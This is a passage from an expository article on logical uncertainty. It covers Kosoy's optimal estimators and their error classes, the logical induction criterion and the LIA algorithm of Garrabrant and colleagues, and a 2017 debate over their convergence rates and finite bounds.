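where the sum runs over all budgets t from 2 upwards. The weights 1/(t·log t) between any large budget and its square add up to about 0.48, so each squaring counts about equally. Their sum over all budgets is infinite, which excludes an error that stays above 0.01 forever. An error of 1/log t belongs to the class, but 1/log log t falls too slowly. The class also has room for the sampling error in Theorem 5.2. Kosoy bounds this error by a multiple of 1/l, and l doubles with each squaring of the budget.

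The right-hand side depends on n because a competitor's running time may grow with n as well as with t. The estimator may then need several squarings to match it, and log log p(n) is roughly the number needed. This number grows very slowly. For p(n) = n³, it rises from about 4.9 when n is a thousand to about 5.9 when n is a million.

The idea goes back to a 2015 post, *Optimal predictor schemes*, whose proof uses the fact that raising t to a power only adds a constant to log log t. In September 2015, *Improved error space for universal optimal predictor schemes* replaced the original class of errors with a smaller one that has analogous existence theorems. The smaller class gives a stronger guarantee because it allows fewer errors.

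### How much of the bound is explicit

The search has an explicit finite bound on how far it falls short of the best program it tries. For l = 20, it comes within 0.016 of the best of two million programs with 99% confidence, and the same formula gives the bound for any other l. As with expert advice, the number of programs affects the error only through its logarithm, while the computation grows in proportion to that number.

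However, few useful algorithms are as short as 20 bits, which is less than three characters of text. The search reaches a competitor with 100 bits of code only when l is 100, which requires a budget of about 10³⁰ steps. For polynomial-time algorithms in general, the theorem guarantees only that a suitable M and p exist for each competitor, which rules out little. If the budgets start at 2²⁰ and each is the square of the one before, the 25th has about 100 million digits. Under the simplified argument, the estimator could be behind by 0.01 at every budget up to that one.

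The class does not require the excess error to tend to zero. For example, it permits an excess of 1/4 at t = 10, 100, 1,000 and every higher power of ten, because the weights of these budgets have a finite sum. Convergence holds only on a weighted average over budgets, which is weaker than ordinary convergence and much weaker than the rates that define some of Kosoy's other error classes.

Kosoy points out another consequence, which is that the theorems treat a function as fully known if it can be computed in quasi-polynomial time. Quasi-polynomial running times, such as n^(log n), grow faster than any polynomial but much more slowly than an exponential. For n = 1,000, n^(log n) is about 10³⁰. An estimator that answers 1/2 at every budget below n^(log n), and answers correctly at every budget above it, counts as perfect in this class.

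The theory bounds the estimator's average squared error relative to that of all polynomial-time algorithms with a stated amount of advice. For samplable problems, it also specifies the estimator's algorithm. But it bounds the estimator's excess error over a given competitor only asymptotically, with no formula for the excess at a given budget.

### Problems without an optimal estimator

Some problems have no optimal estimator unless it receives advice. Suppose all questions of size n have the same answer, either 0 or 1. An optimal estimator's competitors include a program that always outputs 0 and one that always outputs 1. The estimator's error can exceed the first program's by at most a small ε₀ and the second's by at most a small ε₁. For every n, one of the two programs makes no errors, so the estimator's error is at most ε₀ + ε₁.

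An optimal estimator for such a problem must therefore be almost perfect. If no efficient algorithm can compute the answer from n, there is no optimal estimator without advice. MIRI attributes such failures to the existence of several incomparable estimators that no single algorithm can improve on simultaneously. With one bit of advice, the problem becomes trivial, because the bit can be the answer.

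More generally, Kosoy proves that an estimator that is optimal without advice is also optimal against competitors with advice of constant length. There are only finitely many advice strings up to a given length, and fixing any one of them turns the competitor into an ordinary program, which can outperform the estimator by at most a small error. Even if the competitor switches between strings as n changes, its advantage is at most the sum of these errors.

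For the class of errors in the existence theorems, the negative result is harder to prove, since an estimator may do badly at some budgets. Kosoy therefore chooses the budget at random, with probabilities proportional to 1/(t·log t), up to a quasi-polynomial limit. Under these weights, the estimator is nearly perfect at most budgets, so rounding its output to 0 or 1 gives the right answer with probability at least 2/3. It follows that a problem has no optimal estimator without advice if its questions can be generated efficiently without advice but no randomized algorithm can find the answer from n in quasi-polynomial time. This is consistent with Theorem 5.2, because a sampler for such a problem would have to find the answer itself.

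The negative results extend to harder problems through reductions. One example is the complete problem Kosoy constructed for NP problems with efficiently generated questions. By Theorem 5.1, it has an optimal estimator with logarithmic advice. It has no optimal estimator without advice if there is an NP problem whose answer depends only on n and that no randomized algorithm can solve in quasi-polynomial time. Kosoy considers it likely that such a problem exists.

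That leaves open whether advice of constant length is enough. It would be enough if these NP problems were all easy on typical inputs, a possibility that complexity theorists call Heuristica and consider unlikely. Otherwise the answer could be yes or no, and Kosoy suggests that this question may be a new way to divide up the possible outcomes for average-case complexity.

### When two estimators must agree

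A probability should depend on the question and the available resources, and not on which of several equally good algorithms one happens to use. Theorem 5.3 establishes this for orthogonal estimators, whose errors no efficient test can predict. If P and Q are orthogonal estimators for the same f, the difference P − Q is a test that an efficient algorithm can compute. Therefore

|E[(P − f)·(P − Q)]| ≤ ε and |E[(Q − f)·(P − Q)]| ≤ ε

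Subtracting the second expectation from the first cancels f and gives

E[(P − Q)²] ≤ 2ε

If ε is 0.00005, the two estimators typically differ by no more than about 0.01. They can still disagree widely on rare questions, and the theorem implies nothing about questions that never occur under D.

This limitation matters for conditional probabilities. Let L be a condition that holds for some of the questions, and let P and Q now be orthogonal estimators for f on just those questions. By Theorem 5.3, P and Q nearly agree where L holds, but the definition does not constrain them where L is false.

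Theorem 5.4 extends the agreement to the questions where L is false, if efficient algorithms can't tell which ones those are. Let R be an orthogonal estimator for L, which is 1 where the condition holds and 0 elsewhere. The theorem assumes that R never falls below δ·Pr(L), where Pr(L) is the overall probability of L and δ is some positive number. Using (P − Q)² as a test of R gives, up to a small error,

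E[R·(P − Q)²] ≈ E[L·(P − Q)²]

The right-hand side includes only questions where L holds, and is small by Theorem 5.3. The left-hand side includes all questions, each with a weight of at least δ·Pr(L). So the average of (P − Q)² over all questions is also small, but its bound is larger by a factor of order 1/(δ·Pr(L)). If L holds for 1% of the questions and δ is 1/2, this factor is 200.

If the product of two primes ends in 1, as in the earlier example, and an efficient algorithm can use only that digit, then R is 1/2. The estimated probability that both primes end in 1, given that their last digits match, is also 1/2. Theorem 5.4 implies that any other orthogonal estimator has nearly the same average value for products whose primes end in 3 and 7, even though those last digits don't match. But if the product ends in 3, an algorithm can tell from that digit that the primes' last digits don't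 match, so R can be 0. The theorem then does not apply, and two estimators may give completely different conditional probabilities.

In classical logic, every statement follows from a false one, so asking what would be true if the digits matched has no useful answer when they do not. Kosoy's theorem gives such questions approximately well-defined probabilities that agree with ordinary reasoning in simple cases. If an efficient algorithm computes f correctly whenever L holds, then under the same assumption about R, the conditional estimates are close to that algorithm's output even where L is false. An earlier post, *Logical counterfactuals using optimal predictor schemes*, gives a similar sufficient condition. MIRI suggested that the framework might help formalize conditionals with impossible premises in decision theory, where an agent may have to consider what would happen if its program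 had a different output.

### What the theory left open

Kosoy's paper does not determine in general which problems have optimal estimators without advice, or how the resulting classes of problems relate to those that complexity theorists already study. Kosoy proposes limiting resources other than time, such as memory or the number of parallel processors. Polynomial time is too generous a limit for the licence-plate example, but a variant that allows only algorithms that run very fast on many processors could treat it.

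Kosoy also hoped to apply the theory to agents. A perfectly rational agent maximizes expected utility, but expected utility is usually infeasible to calculate exactly, so an optimal estimate could take its place. This is harder when the quantity being estimated depends on the estimates themselves, as when players in a game predict each other's choices. The paper mentions existence results for such "reflective" systems but does not include them. Those results require advice strings chosen at random and use a fixed-point theorem to guarantee a set of estimates consistent with their own effects. *Reflection with optimal predictors* explains that the earlier existence theorems do not apply directly to this case and proves new ones for it.

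## September 2016: What logical induction guarantees

Unlike Kosoy's optimal estimators, the logical induction of Garrabrant and colleagues doesn't need a distribution over questions. It gives probabilities even to sentences that no proof will settle, and revises those probabilities day by day. The test is whether an efficient betting strategy could make unlimited money from them, rather than how large their average squared error is.

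In one of their examples, φₙ is the sentence "the digit of π at position Ack(n, n) after the decimal point is a 7," where Ack is the Ackermann function, which grows extremely fast. The first three positions are 3, 7 and 61, which hold the digits 1, 6 and 5, so φ₁, φ₂ and φ₃ are false. The fourth position is a number far too long to write out, but φ₄ is still short because it contains the function's definition and not its value. A program could in principle compute any of these digits, so every φₙ has a proof or a disproof.

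### The criterion

A market is a computable sequence of price lists P₁, P₂, P₃ and so on, one for each day. A share of φ₄ is worth $1 if φ₄ is true and nothing if it is false. If P₁₀₀(φ₄) is 0.10, the reasoner must buy or sell shares of φ₄ for 10 cents on day 100, and we read the price as a probability of 10%.

Theorems are supplied by a deductive process, a computable sequence of finite sets of sentences D₁, D₂, D₃, ..., each containing the one before. For example, Dₙ could contain every theorem of Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers, that has a proof of at most n characters. The negation of φ₃ would then appear fairly early. If φ₄ is false, its negation would also appear, but at a vastly larger n.

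A world assigns "true" or "false" to every sentence. It is plausible on day n if it makes everything in Dₙ true and obeys the rules for "and," "or" and "not." It does not have to obey arithmetic, so until the deductive process produces the relevant theorem, it can make the 61st digit both a 5 and a 7. Each new theorem can rule out some plausible worlds.

A trader supplies a trading strategy for each day. The strategy is a formula that gives the number of shares of each sentence to buy or sell, based on the prices up to and including that day's. The trader is efficiently computable if a program can write out the formula for day n in time polynomial in n.

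The formula must also be continuous in the prices. A trader can buy a whole share of φₙ at 8 cents or less, nothing at 10 cents or more, and a proportional fraction in between, such as half a share at 9 cents. It can't jump from a whole share to nothing at 10 cents. This rule is needed because sentences can refer to the market itself. Let χ be the sentence "the price of χ today is below 50 cents." At any price below 50 cents, χ is true and worth $1, and at any other price it is worthless. If a trader could buy χ below 50 cents and sell it otherwise, it would profit at every possible price. A continuous trader that buys at some prices and sells at others must make no trade at some price in between.

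A trader's net worth in a given world is its cash plus what its shares would be worth in that world. The trader exploits the market if its net worth, across every day and every world plausible on that day, never falls below some fixed amount but has no upper limit. Suppose the market always sells "the 61st digit is a 5" for 50 cents, and a trader buys one share a day. If the sentence is proved on day 1,000, the trader's lowest plausible net worth before then is −$499.50. On day 1,000 its net worth is $500 in every plausible world, and it rises by 50 cents each day after that, so the trader exploits the market.

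A trader's gains only have to be possible. If the price of a sentence that the axioms neither prove nor refute tends to zero, a trader can buy one share at 50 cents or less, another at 25 cents or less, then 12.5 cents, and so on, without spending more than $1. The sentence always remains true in some plausible world, and in those worlds the shares are worth more and more, though they will never pay out because no proof will settle the sentence.

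A market is a logical inductor if no efficiently computable trader exploits it. As Levine (2026) puts it in *Math for AI safety*, no trader with bounded risk can make unbounded profit.

The criterion allows a trader to make any amount of profit, as long as the profit stops growing. A trader that makes a billion dollars and then never trades again does not exploit the market. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that if two markets differ on only finitely many days, either both are logical inductors or neither is. If the first trillion price lists of a logical inductor were replaced with zeros, it would still be a logical inductor. So the criterion alone does not constrain the price of any sentence on any particular day.

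### Three guarantees in the limit

*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter account of the theory, gives the intuition behind its theorems. If a polynomial-time method can identify a pattern in logic and the prices never come to reflect it, a trader can use the method to exploit the market. A logical inductor's prices must therefore eventually reflect every such pattern.

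The first guarantee, provability induction, applies to theorems. Let s₁, s₂, s₃ and so on be theorems, and suppose that a program can write out sₙ in time polynomial in n. Then

Pₙ(sₙ) → 1 as n → ∞

For sentences that the axioms refute, the limit is 0. Suppose a program computes the digits of π by a method that always works, although the axioms cannot prove that it always works. Let sₙ state that the program gives the right digit at position Ack(n, n). Proving sₙ may require the whole computation, which could finish long after day n. But for all sufficiently large n, the price of sₙ is close to $1 by day n.

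Garrabrant and colleagues call this learning "in a timely manner." This means that for every ε > 0 there is a day N such that, for all n after N, the price of the nth sentence on day n is within ε of its target. They point out that the definition does not limit how large N may be. The prices are timely only compared with the proofs, which may arrive later by an ever-growing margin.

The proof uses a trader that buys a share of sₙ when its price is below 1 − ε, waits for the deductive process to prove sₙ, and then looks for the next opportunity. Each purchase earns at least ε, so if the price were too low on infinitely many days, the trader's profits would be unbounded. The price is therefore too low on only finitely many days, but the proof doesn't determine how many.

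Slow proofs also keep this trader out of the market most of the time. If the proof of sₙ arrives on day 2ⁿ, a trader that holds one share at a time can buy on days 1, 2, 4, 16 and 65,536, and then not again until day 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶. "Logical Induction" uses such traders to keep the proofs simple, and notes that cleverer ones could exploit the same mispricing faster.

The second guarantee concerns sentences that look random, such as the φₙ. To define this, let a weighting assign each φₙ a weight wₙ between 0 and 1, with an infinite total. The weights may depend on the market's prices, as long as an efficient program can write out a continuous formula for them. Let tᵢ be 1 if φᵢ is true and 0 if it is false. The sequence is pseudorandom with frequency p if, for every such weighting,

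(w₁t₁ + … + wₙtₙ) / (w₁ + … + wₙ) → p as n → ∞

In other words, no efficient method can pick out a subsequence in which the long-run share of true sentences differs from p. The theorem on learning pseudorandom frequencies states that if a program can write out φₙ in time polynomial in n, every φₙ has a proof or a disproof, and the sequence is pseudorandom with frequency p, then

Pₙ(φₙ) → p as n → ∞

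Assuming the digits of π at the Ackermann positions are as unpredictable as they seem, the price of φₙ on day n tends to 10 cents, though the price of each individual φₙ still eventually goes to $0 or $1. The proof again uses a trader. If the price were 8 cents or less infinitely often, the trader could buy at those times and make an average of at least 2 cents a share, because about one share in ten would pay $1. The theorem's assumption about frequencies and its conclusion about prices are both statements about limits, and neither comes with a rate.

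Calibration can fail for long periods even if every price is reasonable. "Logical Induction" gives an example with sentences in blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. Each block is assigned a digit of π, and its sentences are all true if that digit is even and all false otherwise. A reasoner who can't predict these digits should give every sentence a probability of 50%. But each new block contains about 90% of all the sentences so far, so the share of true sentences is at least 90% after a true block and at most about 10% after a false one. The share may therefore never converge. In such cases, the paper's calibration theorem guarantees only that the share comes arbitrarily close to the stated probability infinitely often.

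The third guarantee, coherence in the limit, has two parts. For every sentence φ, the price converges to some number:

P∞(φ) = lim Pₙ(φ) as n → ∞

These limiting prices then obey the laws of probability. Every theorem has a limiting price of 1, every refutable sentence has a limiting price of 0, and if the axioms prove that φ and ψ are not both true, then

P∞(φ or ψ) = P∞(φ) + P∞(ψ)

The prices converge because a trader could exploit any price that didn't. If the price of φ₄ kept moving between 5 cents and 15 cents, a trader could repeatedly buy low and sell high, making 10 cents each time without ever holding more than one share.

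Coherence in the limit concerns sentences that stay fixed as the days pass, whereas the first two guarantees concern a new sentence every day. It is much easier to achieve. Garrabrant and colleagues note that Abram Demski had published an algorithm with this property in 2012, and that a reasoner could have it while assigning 100% to two incompatible claims until the day it computes the answer. To exclude this, they prove a further theorem about sets of sentences of which exactly one is true. For example, ten sentences give the possible digits at position Ack(n, n), and the total of their prices on day n tends to $1 as n grows. If the total stayed at 80 cents, a trader could buy one share of each and gain 20 cents without knowing the digit.

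Limiting prices have a more basic weakness, which *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel, 2026) discusses for probabilities over arithmetic in general. The paper shows that some probability functions that respect provability are computable in the limit, meaning that a program can produce estimates that converge to each probability. But there is no guarantee at any finite step that the current estimate is close, or even a guarantee about whether it is too high or too low. The paper contrasts this with large-sample statistics, where scientists trust a limit theorem only if the rate of convergence is reasonable. The same criticism applies to P∞, which is computable in the limit because the daily prices are computable.

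### How the algorithm sets its prices

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that for every deductive process, there is a computable market that meets the criterion. They prove it by building an algorithm called LIA from three parts.

MarketMaker sets prices against a single trader. If the trader's strategy for the day involves k sentences, a list of their prices is a point in a k-dimensional cube. An adjustment map adds to each price the number of shares the trader would buy at these prices, or subtracts the number it would sell, and cuts off the result at 0 and 1. For instance, if the trader would buy 0.3 shares of φ₄ at 4 cents, the adjusted price is 34 cents. The map is continuous because the strategy is, so by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem it leaves some list of prices unchanged. At those prices the trader buys only sentences that cost $1 and sells only sentences that cost nothing, so it cannot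 gain from any trade, whichever sentences turn out to be true.

The fixed point may involve irrational prices, and the theorem does not provide a way to find it. MarketMaker therefore searches through all finite lists of rational prices by brute force. For each list, it calculates the trader's gain under every assignment of "true" and "false" to the k sentences, and it stops at the first list where the gain on day n is never more than 2⁻ⁿ dollars. By continuity, such lists exist near the fixed point. Even with ten sentences and prices in whole cents, there are 101¹⁰ lists to try, or about 10²⁰, and the permitted gain halves every day. Since the permitted gains of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on add up to $1, the trader's total gain never reaches $1.

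One trader's losses could hide another's profits if the algorithm simply added their trades together. Budgeter prevents this by capping a trader's losses at a budget of b dollars. Suppose b is 1 and the trader has already lost 60 cents in some plausible world. If today's trade would lose another 80 cents in that world, Budgeter halves the whole trade so that it loses only the remaining 40 cents. From the next day on, the trader makes no trades. A trader that would never use up its budget is unaffected. To check every plausible world, Budgeter runs a second exhaustive search, this time through assignments of "true" and "false."

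TradingFirm combines all efficiently computable traders into one. It lists every pair of a program and a polynomial, and runs each program for at most the number of steps that its polynomial allows. If the program doesn't produce a valid strategy in that time, it makes no trade that day. On day n, only the first n traders on the list take part. The right budget for a trader is unknown, so TradingFirm includes a copy of each one with every whole-dollar budget. It multiplies the trades of trader k with budget b by

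2^(−k−b)

For trader 20 with a budget of $5, this is about one part in 34 million. Each copy can lose at most its budget, and the sum of b·2^(−k−b) over all k and b is 2, so the copies together can never lose more than $2. If trader k with budget b has a net gain of G dollars, the combined trader therefore gains at least

2^(−k−b)·G − 2

If any efficient trader exploited the market, one of its copies would too, and neither G nor the combined trader's gain would have an upper limit. But each day LIA runs MarketMaker against the combined trader, which keeps that trader's total gain below $1. So no efficient trader exploits LIA. The same inequalities imply a finite cap on each trader's gain, although the proof uses them only to rule out unlimited gains.

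Like prediction with expert advice, LIA combines many simple strategies and gives less weight to those further down a list. But its traders do not have to make forecasts. A trader can correct the prices of the ten possible digits when they add up to 80 cents, even if it has no opinion about any one digit. "Logical Induction" attributes much of the theory's success to letting traders act without making forecasts.

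### Runtime and convergence

Traders must run in polynomial time, but the market only has to be computable, so LIA can take far longer to compute each day's prices than any trader takes to choose its trades. Garrabrant and colleagues do not state a running time for LIA. They call it underspecified because it depends on the order in which the algorithm lists the traders and the rational numbers, and explain that they wrote the definitions for theoretical clarity rather than efficiency.

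The theory does not depend on polynomial time either. Linear-time traders would give a weaker inductor that takes less time to run. An online post, *logical inductors contain logical inductors over other complexity classes*, proves that an ordinary logical inductor's prices on days 2^(2ⁿ) form a logical inductor against exponential-time traders, relative to the deductive process on the same days. The fifth day of the new market is day 4,294,967,296 of the old one. A "day" in this theory is therefore a stage of the calculation with no fixed computing time.

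Garrabrant and colleagues expect a trade-off between how long an inductor takes to compute each day's prices and how quickly the prices converge. They leave quantifying it to others, but prove one limit on every logical inductor over axioms that can describe all computations. If a function f(φ, ε) gives, for every provable sentence φ, a day after which φ's price always exceeds 1 − ε, then no program can compute f.

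If a program could compute f, one could find out whether any given φ is provable by running two searches at once. The first looks for a proof of φ. The second looks for a whole number b and a day later than f(φ, 1/b) on which the price is 1 − 1/b or less. If φ is provable, the first search succeeds and the second can't. If φ is not provable, the second search succeeds because the limiting price is below 1. This follows from the argument about independent sentences, with selling in place of buying. But deciding provability for every sentence is known to be impossible, so no program can compute f.

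This result rules out any computable formula that gives, for every provable sentence, how long one must wait. It doesn't rule out such formulas for narrower classes of sentences. It also concerns only the last day on which a price is too low, not the number of such days, so it doesn't rule out something like a mistake bound.

"Logical Induction" lists 17 properties that earlier writers had wanted from a reasoner under logical uncertainty, and claims the first 12 for LIA. It acknowledges "ample room to disagree" about the properties that hold only asymptotically or with slowly vanishing errors. It describes the algorithm as theoretically interesting but impractical, with "abysmal runtime," and compares it to Solomonoff induction, an uncomputable ideal method of prediction that influenced practical ones. The paper considers it an untested empirical question whether a version with a few constant-time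 and linear-time traders and approximate prices would work well in some limited domain.

Another open question in "Logical Induction" is what would follow if a false mathematical statement were true. A logical inductor may have sensible probabilities conditional on such a statement before it is disproved, but the paper doesn't prove this, whereas Kosoy's theory gives conditions under which such probabilities are nearly unique. The paper also lacks a good account of how a reasoner invents new theories, since LIA simply tries every polynomial-time method of finding patterns.

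Finally, LIA does not make decisions, even about what to think about. A user cannot tell it to concentrate on Goldbach's conjecture, for example. "Logical Induction" suggests that an agent with limited computing power might consult a logical inductor to find out which other facts bear on the conjecture, but calls such ideas speculative. Levine suggests that an agent use the prices to judge whether another program will cooperate with it when no proof is available yet. The agent would then have a probability to act on, but no theorem in "Logical Induction" limits how much it could lose by doing so, which later became a separate objection.

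## 2017: The dispute over convergence rates and the finite bounds inside the construction

In 2017 a blogger named Rob published a critique of logical induction on Tumblr. Tarn Fletcher linked to it on a research forum under the title *some criticisms of the logical induction paper*, and a long argument followed in the comments. Kosoy defended the theory there, but later became one of its main critics. A commenter whom Kosoy addressed as Alex thought the problem was more serious than Kosoy did. Sam Eisenstat, who also worked on logical uncertainty, pointed out that the algorithm LIA satisfies a finite bound that the original paper had not made explicit.

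Rob accepted the theorems but objected to the definition behind them. Whether efficient traders can make unlimited profits depends on whether the market eventually corrects each error they could exploit, not on how long the correction takes. Rob concluded that we can't infer anything about how an algorithm behaves in any finite time from the fact that it is a logical inductor.

He compared two ways of finding a root of a function. Newton's method uses the slope of the function at each guess to choose the next one. The other is to try every fraction from a list in arbitrary order, which also gets as close to the root as one likes. For the square root of 2, Newton's method starts at 1 and takes three steps to reach 577/408, which is off by about 0.000002. Trying the fractions between 1 and 2 in order of their denominators would take about 50,000 attempts to get as close. Rob thought LIA's list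 of all possible traders resembled the list of fractions.

He also complained that the guarantees are only pointwise. Provability induction, for example, applies to every efficiently computable sequence of theorems, but the day after which prices are accurate to within ε depends on the sequence, and no single day works for all of them. On any day N, LIA gives a price above zero to only finitely many sentences, so some theorem still has a price of zero. A sequence can have that theorem as its Nth member and "1 + 1 = 2" everywhere else. The program that generates this sequence is short apart from the stored theorem, and on day N the market's price for the Nth member is off by 1, the largest possible error.

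Kosoy replied that half of theoretical computer science consists of asymptotic results. In statistical learning theory, for instance, a learner that picks the hypothesis with the fewest errors on its data converges to the best one in the class if the class is not too rich. Neural networks of a fixed size form such a class. Finding the best network is NP-hard, so engineers use gradient descent, which improves a network in small steps, but Kosoy remarked that nobody knew why it worked. Kosoy considered LIA a similar proof that certain goals are achievable, and thought efficient versions for large natural classes of problems might follow.

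Kosoy considered pointwise convergence unavoidable. If two hypotheses first disagree in round one billion, no learner can tell which is right before then. A Bayesian learner takes longer to recognise a hypothesis with a low prior probability, and people take longer to notice a complex pattern than a simple one. Kosoy responded to the complaint about missing rates by pointing to a classic theorem by Blackwell and Dubins on the "merging of opinions" in Bayesian forecasting. The theorem gives no rate either, yet over 500 later works had cited it.

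This answers the demand for a uniform guarantee better than the demand for a rate. The bound for prediction with expert advice is pointwise when the experts have unequal weights, but it is still an explicit formula for each expert. Rob's objection would be much weaker if logical inductors had a formula like that.

### Why no program can compute the waiting time

Alex argued that for the limiting prices, such a formula is impossible. Suppose that for any sentence φ and any margin ε, a program could compute a day N(φ, ε) after which the price of φ always stays within ε of its limit. One could then sort sentences into two groups as follows:

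1. Compute N(φ, 1/3) and run the market until a later day.
2. Put φ in the set S if its price on that day is above 1/2, and leave it out otherwise.

If φ is provable, its limiting price is 1, so its price on that day is at least 2/3 and φ goes into S. If φ is refutable, its limiting price is 0, so its price on that day is at most 1/3 and φ is left out. A sentence that the axioms neither prove nor refute may be in S or not. A program could therefore decide membership in S, which contains every provable sentence and no refutable one.

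No such set exists if the axioms are consistent and strong enough to verify any finished computation. Gödel's technique for self-reference lets us write a sentence ψ that means "the program does not put ψ in S." If the program puts ψ in S, the axioms can verify that computation and so refute ψ, which means S contains a refutable sentence. If the program leaves ψ out, the axioms can verify that too and so prove ψ, which means S lacks a provable sentence. Both cases contradict what we know about S, so no program can compute N.

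The impossibility result in "Logical Induction" is stronger in one respect, because it rules out even a function that gives the right waiting time only for provable sentences. But its proof uses the fact that a logical inductor never becomes certain of a sentence that the axioms leave open. Alex's argument doesn't use this fact, and it applies to any computable prices that converge for every sentence and tend to 1 for provable sentences and 0 for refutable ones. It does not apply to a family of questions that a known procedure can always settle, such as questions about the digits of π.

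Alex drew a pessimistic conclusion from this. A slow algorithm for a problem may lead to a fast one, but not if the problem is known to have no fast algorithm. Alex thought that logical induction was in a similar position, with computability in place of speed, and also compared it to a quick randomized algorithm that is right only slightly more than half the time. A majority vote over many runs would be reliable, but nobody could complete enough of them. If the chance of a right answer were 1/2 + 2⁻⁵⁰, for example, the vote would need on the order of 2¹⁰⁰ runs, or about 10³⁰. Similarly, an efficient approximation to logical induction might complete each day quickly but never get through enough days.

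Alex acknowledged that prices can be reasonable long before they approach their limits, as with the price of 10 cents for an unknown digit of π. But the theorems about such prices also describe only what happens eventually.

Kosoy replied that Alex was concerned with formal logic, while Kosoy mainly wanted to use the same methods for forecasting. A forecaster who predicts tomorrow's observation finds out tomorrow whether the prediction was right, so forecasting avoids the difficulty of separating provable from refutable sentences. Rob answered that slow convergence matters even more in forecasting.

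### Traders that know the answer in advance

Eisenstat explained why there can be no guarantee that covers all traders at once, such as a day after which no trader can increase its wealth by more than 1%. The definition of an efficient trader limits its running time but not the length of its program, so a trader can have any finite list of facts built in. After any given day, the market will at some point assign a tiny probability to a true sentence, and a trader with that sentence built in can greatly increase its wealth.

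Eisenstat mentioned that self-reference produces such sentences. One way is to write a thousand sentences, numbered 0 to 999, where sentence j states that it has the lowest price of the thousand today, with ties going to the lowest number. Exactly one of them is true, and by the theorem on such sets, their prices add up to about $1 on a late enough day. The true sentence has the lowest price, which is therefore at most about a tenth of a cent.

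If a thousand efficient traders each spend $1 on a different sentence that day and never trade again, one of them turns its dollar into at least $1,000. There will always be later days on which a trader in another such group can do the same. These traders win because their programs happen to contain the right number, not because prices failed to reflect a pattern.

Eisenstat suggested a different kind of uniformity, in which a simple formula limits how much each trader can ever multiply its wealth. The limit may differ between traders but holds every day. He compared this limit to a mistake bound. LIA already has this property, with a limit that depends on the trader's initial wealth.

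He also thought Rob underestimated what one trader can do. A single efficient trader can look for proofs by many methods, check the prices of a growing set of sentences for consistency, and bet on a growing number of statistical patterns. If such a trader can no longer profit, the market's prices are already good in many ways, so a guarantee against finitely many traders could be very useful.

### The limit on each trader's winnings

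The bound follows from adding up the traders' wealth. LIA's combined trader multiplies the trades of trader k with budget b by 2^(−k−b). On this reduced scale, that copy starts with b·2^(−k−b) dollars, and all the copies together start with $2. The combined trader always gains less than $1, so the copies together always have less than $3 in every world that is still plausible. No copy can lose more than its budget, so no copy's wealth is ever negative, and therefore no single copy can have $3 or more.

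Let G be the amount that trader k has gained. If its losses have always stayed below b dollars, the copy with budget b has made exactly the same trades on the reduced scale, so

2^(−k−b)·(b + G) < 3

and therefore

G < 3 × 2^(k+b)

For trader 20 with a budget of $1, the right-hand side is 3 × 2²¹ = 6,291,456, so the trader can gain at most about $6.3 million, however long the market runs.

If a trader profits each time the market makes a certain error, a limit on its winnings also limits the number of those errors. Suppose trader 20 looks for theorems that the market sells for 90 cents. It buys one share, waits until the deductive process proves the theorem, and then looks for another. It earns 10 cents each time and never has more than 90 cents at risk, so a budget of $1 is enough. Under the bound, it can do this at most about 63 million times.

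The trader can do much better by reinvesting. If it has W dollars, it buys W shares at 90 cents each and keeps the remaining tenth of its money. Once the theorem is proved, the shares are worth W dollars, and the trader has 1.1 times as much as before. After m purchases its original dollar has grown to 1.1ᵐ dollars. The bound limits its wealth to less than $6,291,456, so

m < ln(6,291,456)/ln(1.1) ≈ 164.3

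The market can therefore make this error at most 164 times while the trader can exploit it. This bound now depends on the trader's weight only through its logarithm, as the bound for expert advice does. Moving the trader ten places down the list multiplies its permitted winnings by 1,024 but adds only about 73 to the permitted number of errors.

Both counts include only errors the trader bets on, and the trader can't place its next bet until the last one has paid out. In the meantime, theorems can sell for 90 cents every day without adding to the count. In the earlier example of slow proofs, the trader's sixth purchase comes on day 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶, so a limit of 164 purchases puts no practical limit on the number of days with errors.

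A trader could hold several unsettled shares at once, but this requires a larger budget, because in some plausible world all of them are still worthless. Ten shares bought at 90 cents each put $9 at risk. A budget of $10 raises the limit on trader 20's winnings from $6.3 million to about $3.2 billion.

The reinvesting trader must also be able to compute its winnings in polynomial time. It can use the market's past prices, but it has to work out for itself which of its bets have paid. If that takes too long, it must either wait before betting again or keep to bets of a fixed size, for which the limit is 63 million rather than 164. Trader k also joins the market only on day k, so the bound does not cover anything it could have won earlier.

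Kosoy had already obtained a bound of this kind in January 2017, in *A measure-theoretic generalization of logical induction*. It replaces LIA's sentences with a much wider class of possible outcomes, including sequences of real numbers, and ignores how much computation this takes. The last line of the final proof bounds a trader's winnings by the total weighted budget of all the other copies, divided by the weight of the trader's own copy. With LIA's weights, this quotient is about 4.2 million for trader 20 with a budget of $1. The bound also allows for anything the trader won before it joined the market. The 4.2 million is lower than 6.3 million because the prices in Kosoy's theory are exact fixed points, so the combined trader gains nothing, whereas LIA's approximate prices let it gain up to $1.

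In the exchange with Rob, Kosoy stated a similar inequality for forecasting, where traders are called gamblers. Give gambler k a weight ξ(k), and divide that weight among copies with different budgets, so that the copy with budget c receives a share ζ(c). Both the weights and the shares add up to 1. If gambler k's losses always stay below b, then

gain of gambler k ≤ (Σ c·ζ(c)) / (ξ(k)·Σ ζ(c))

where the sum in the numerator covers all budgets c and the one in the denominator only those above b. The numerator is the average budget. The denominator is the total weight of those copies of gambler k that have more money than they need, all of which make the same bets. If the average budget is $2, half the copies have a budget above b, and gambler k has a weight of one in a million, the gambler can win at most $4 million. Kosoy noted that this resembles a bound on the number of mistakes and does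 not limit the time to convergence.

### Whether the order of the traders matters

These bounds depend heavily on a trader's position in the list. In LIA the order is arbitrary, and the weights halve with each place. Suppose the list goes from short programs to long ones. About 10³⁰ programs are shorter than 100 bits, so a trader with a 100-bit program has a position k of at least about 10³⁰. It does not take part until day 10³⁰, and even if the trader reinvests, the market can make the same 10% error about 9 × 10³⁰ times. Rob was referring to this kind of delay when he wrote that, on any given day, almost none of the traders in the proof have had any influence yet.

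Rob proposed a thought experiment in which LIA stops adding traders after the first 3↑↑↑3, a number too large to write out in ordinary notation. The algorithm would lose its guarantees against all efficient traders, but its output would not change within anyone's lifetime. He concluded that the infinite list, on which the theory depends, has nothing to do with whether the algorithm is useful.

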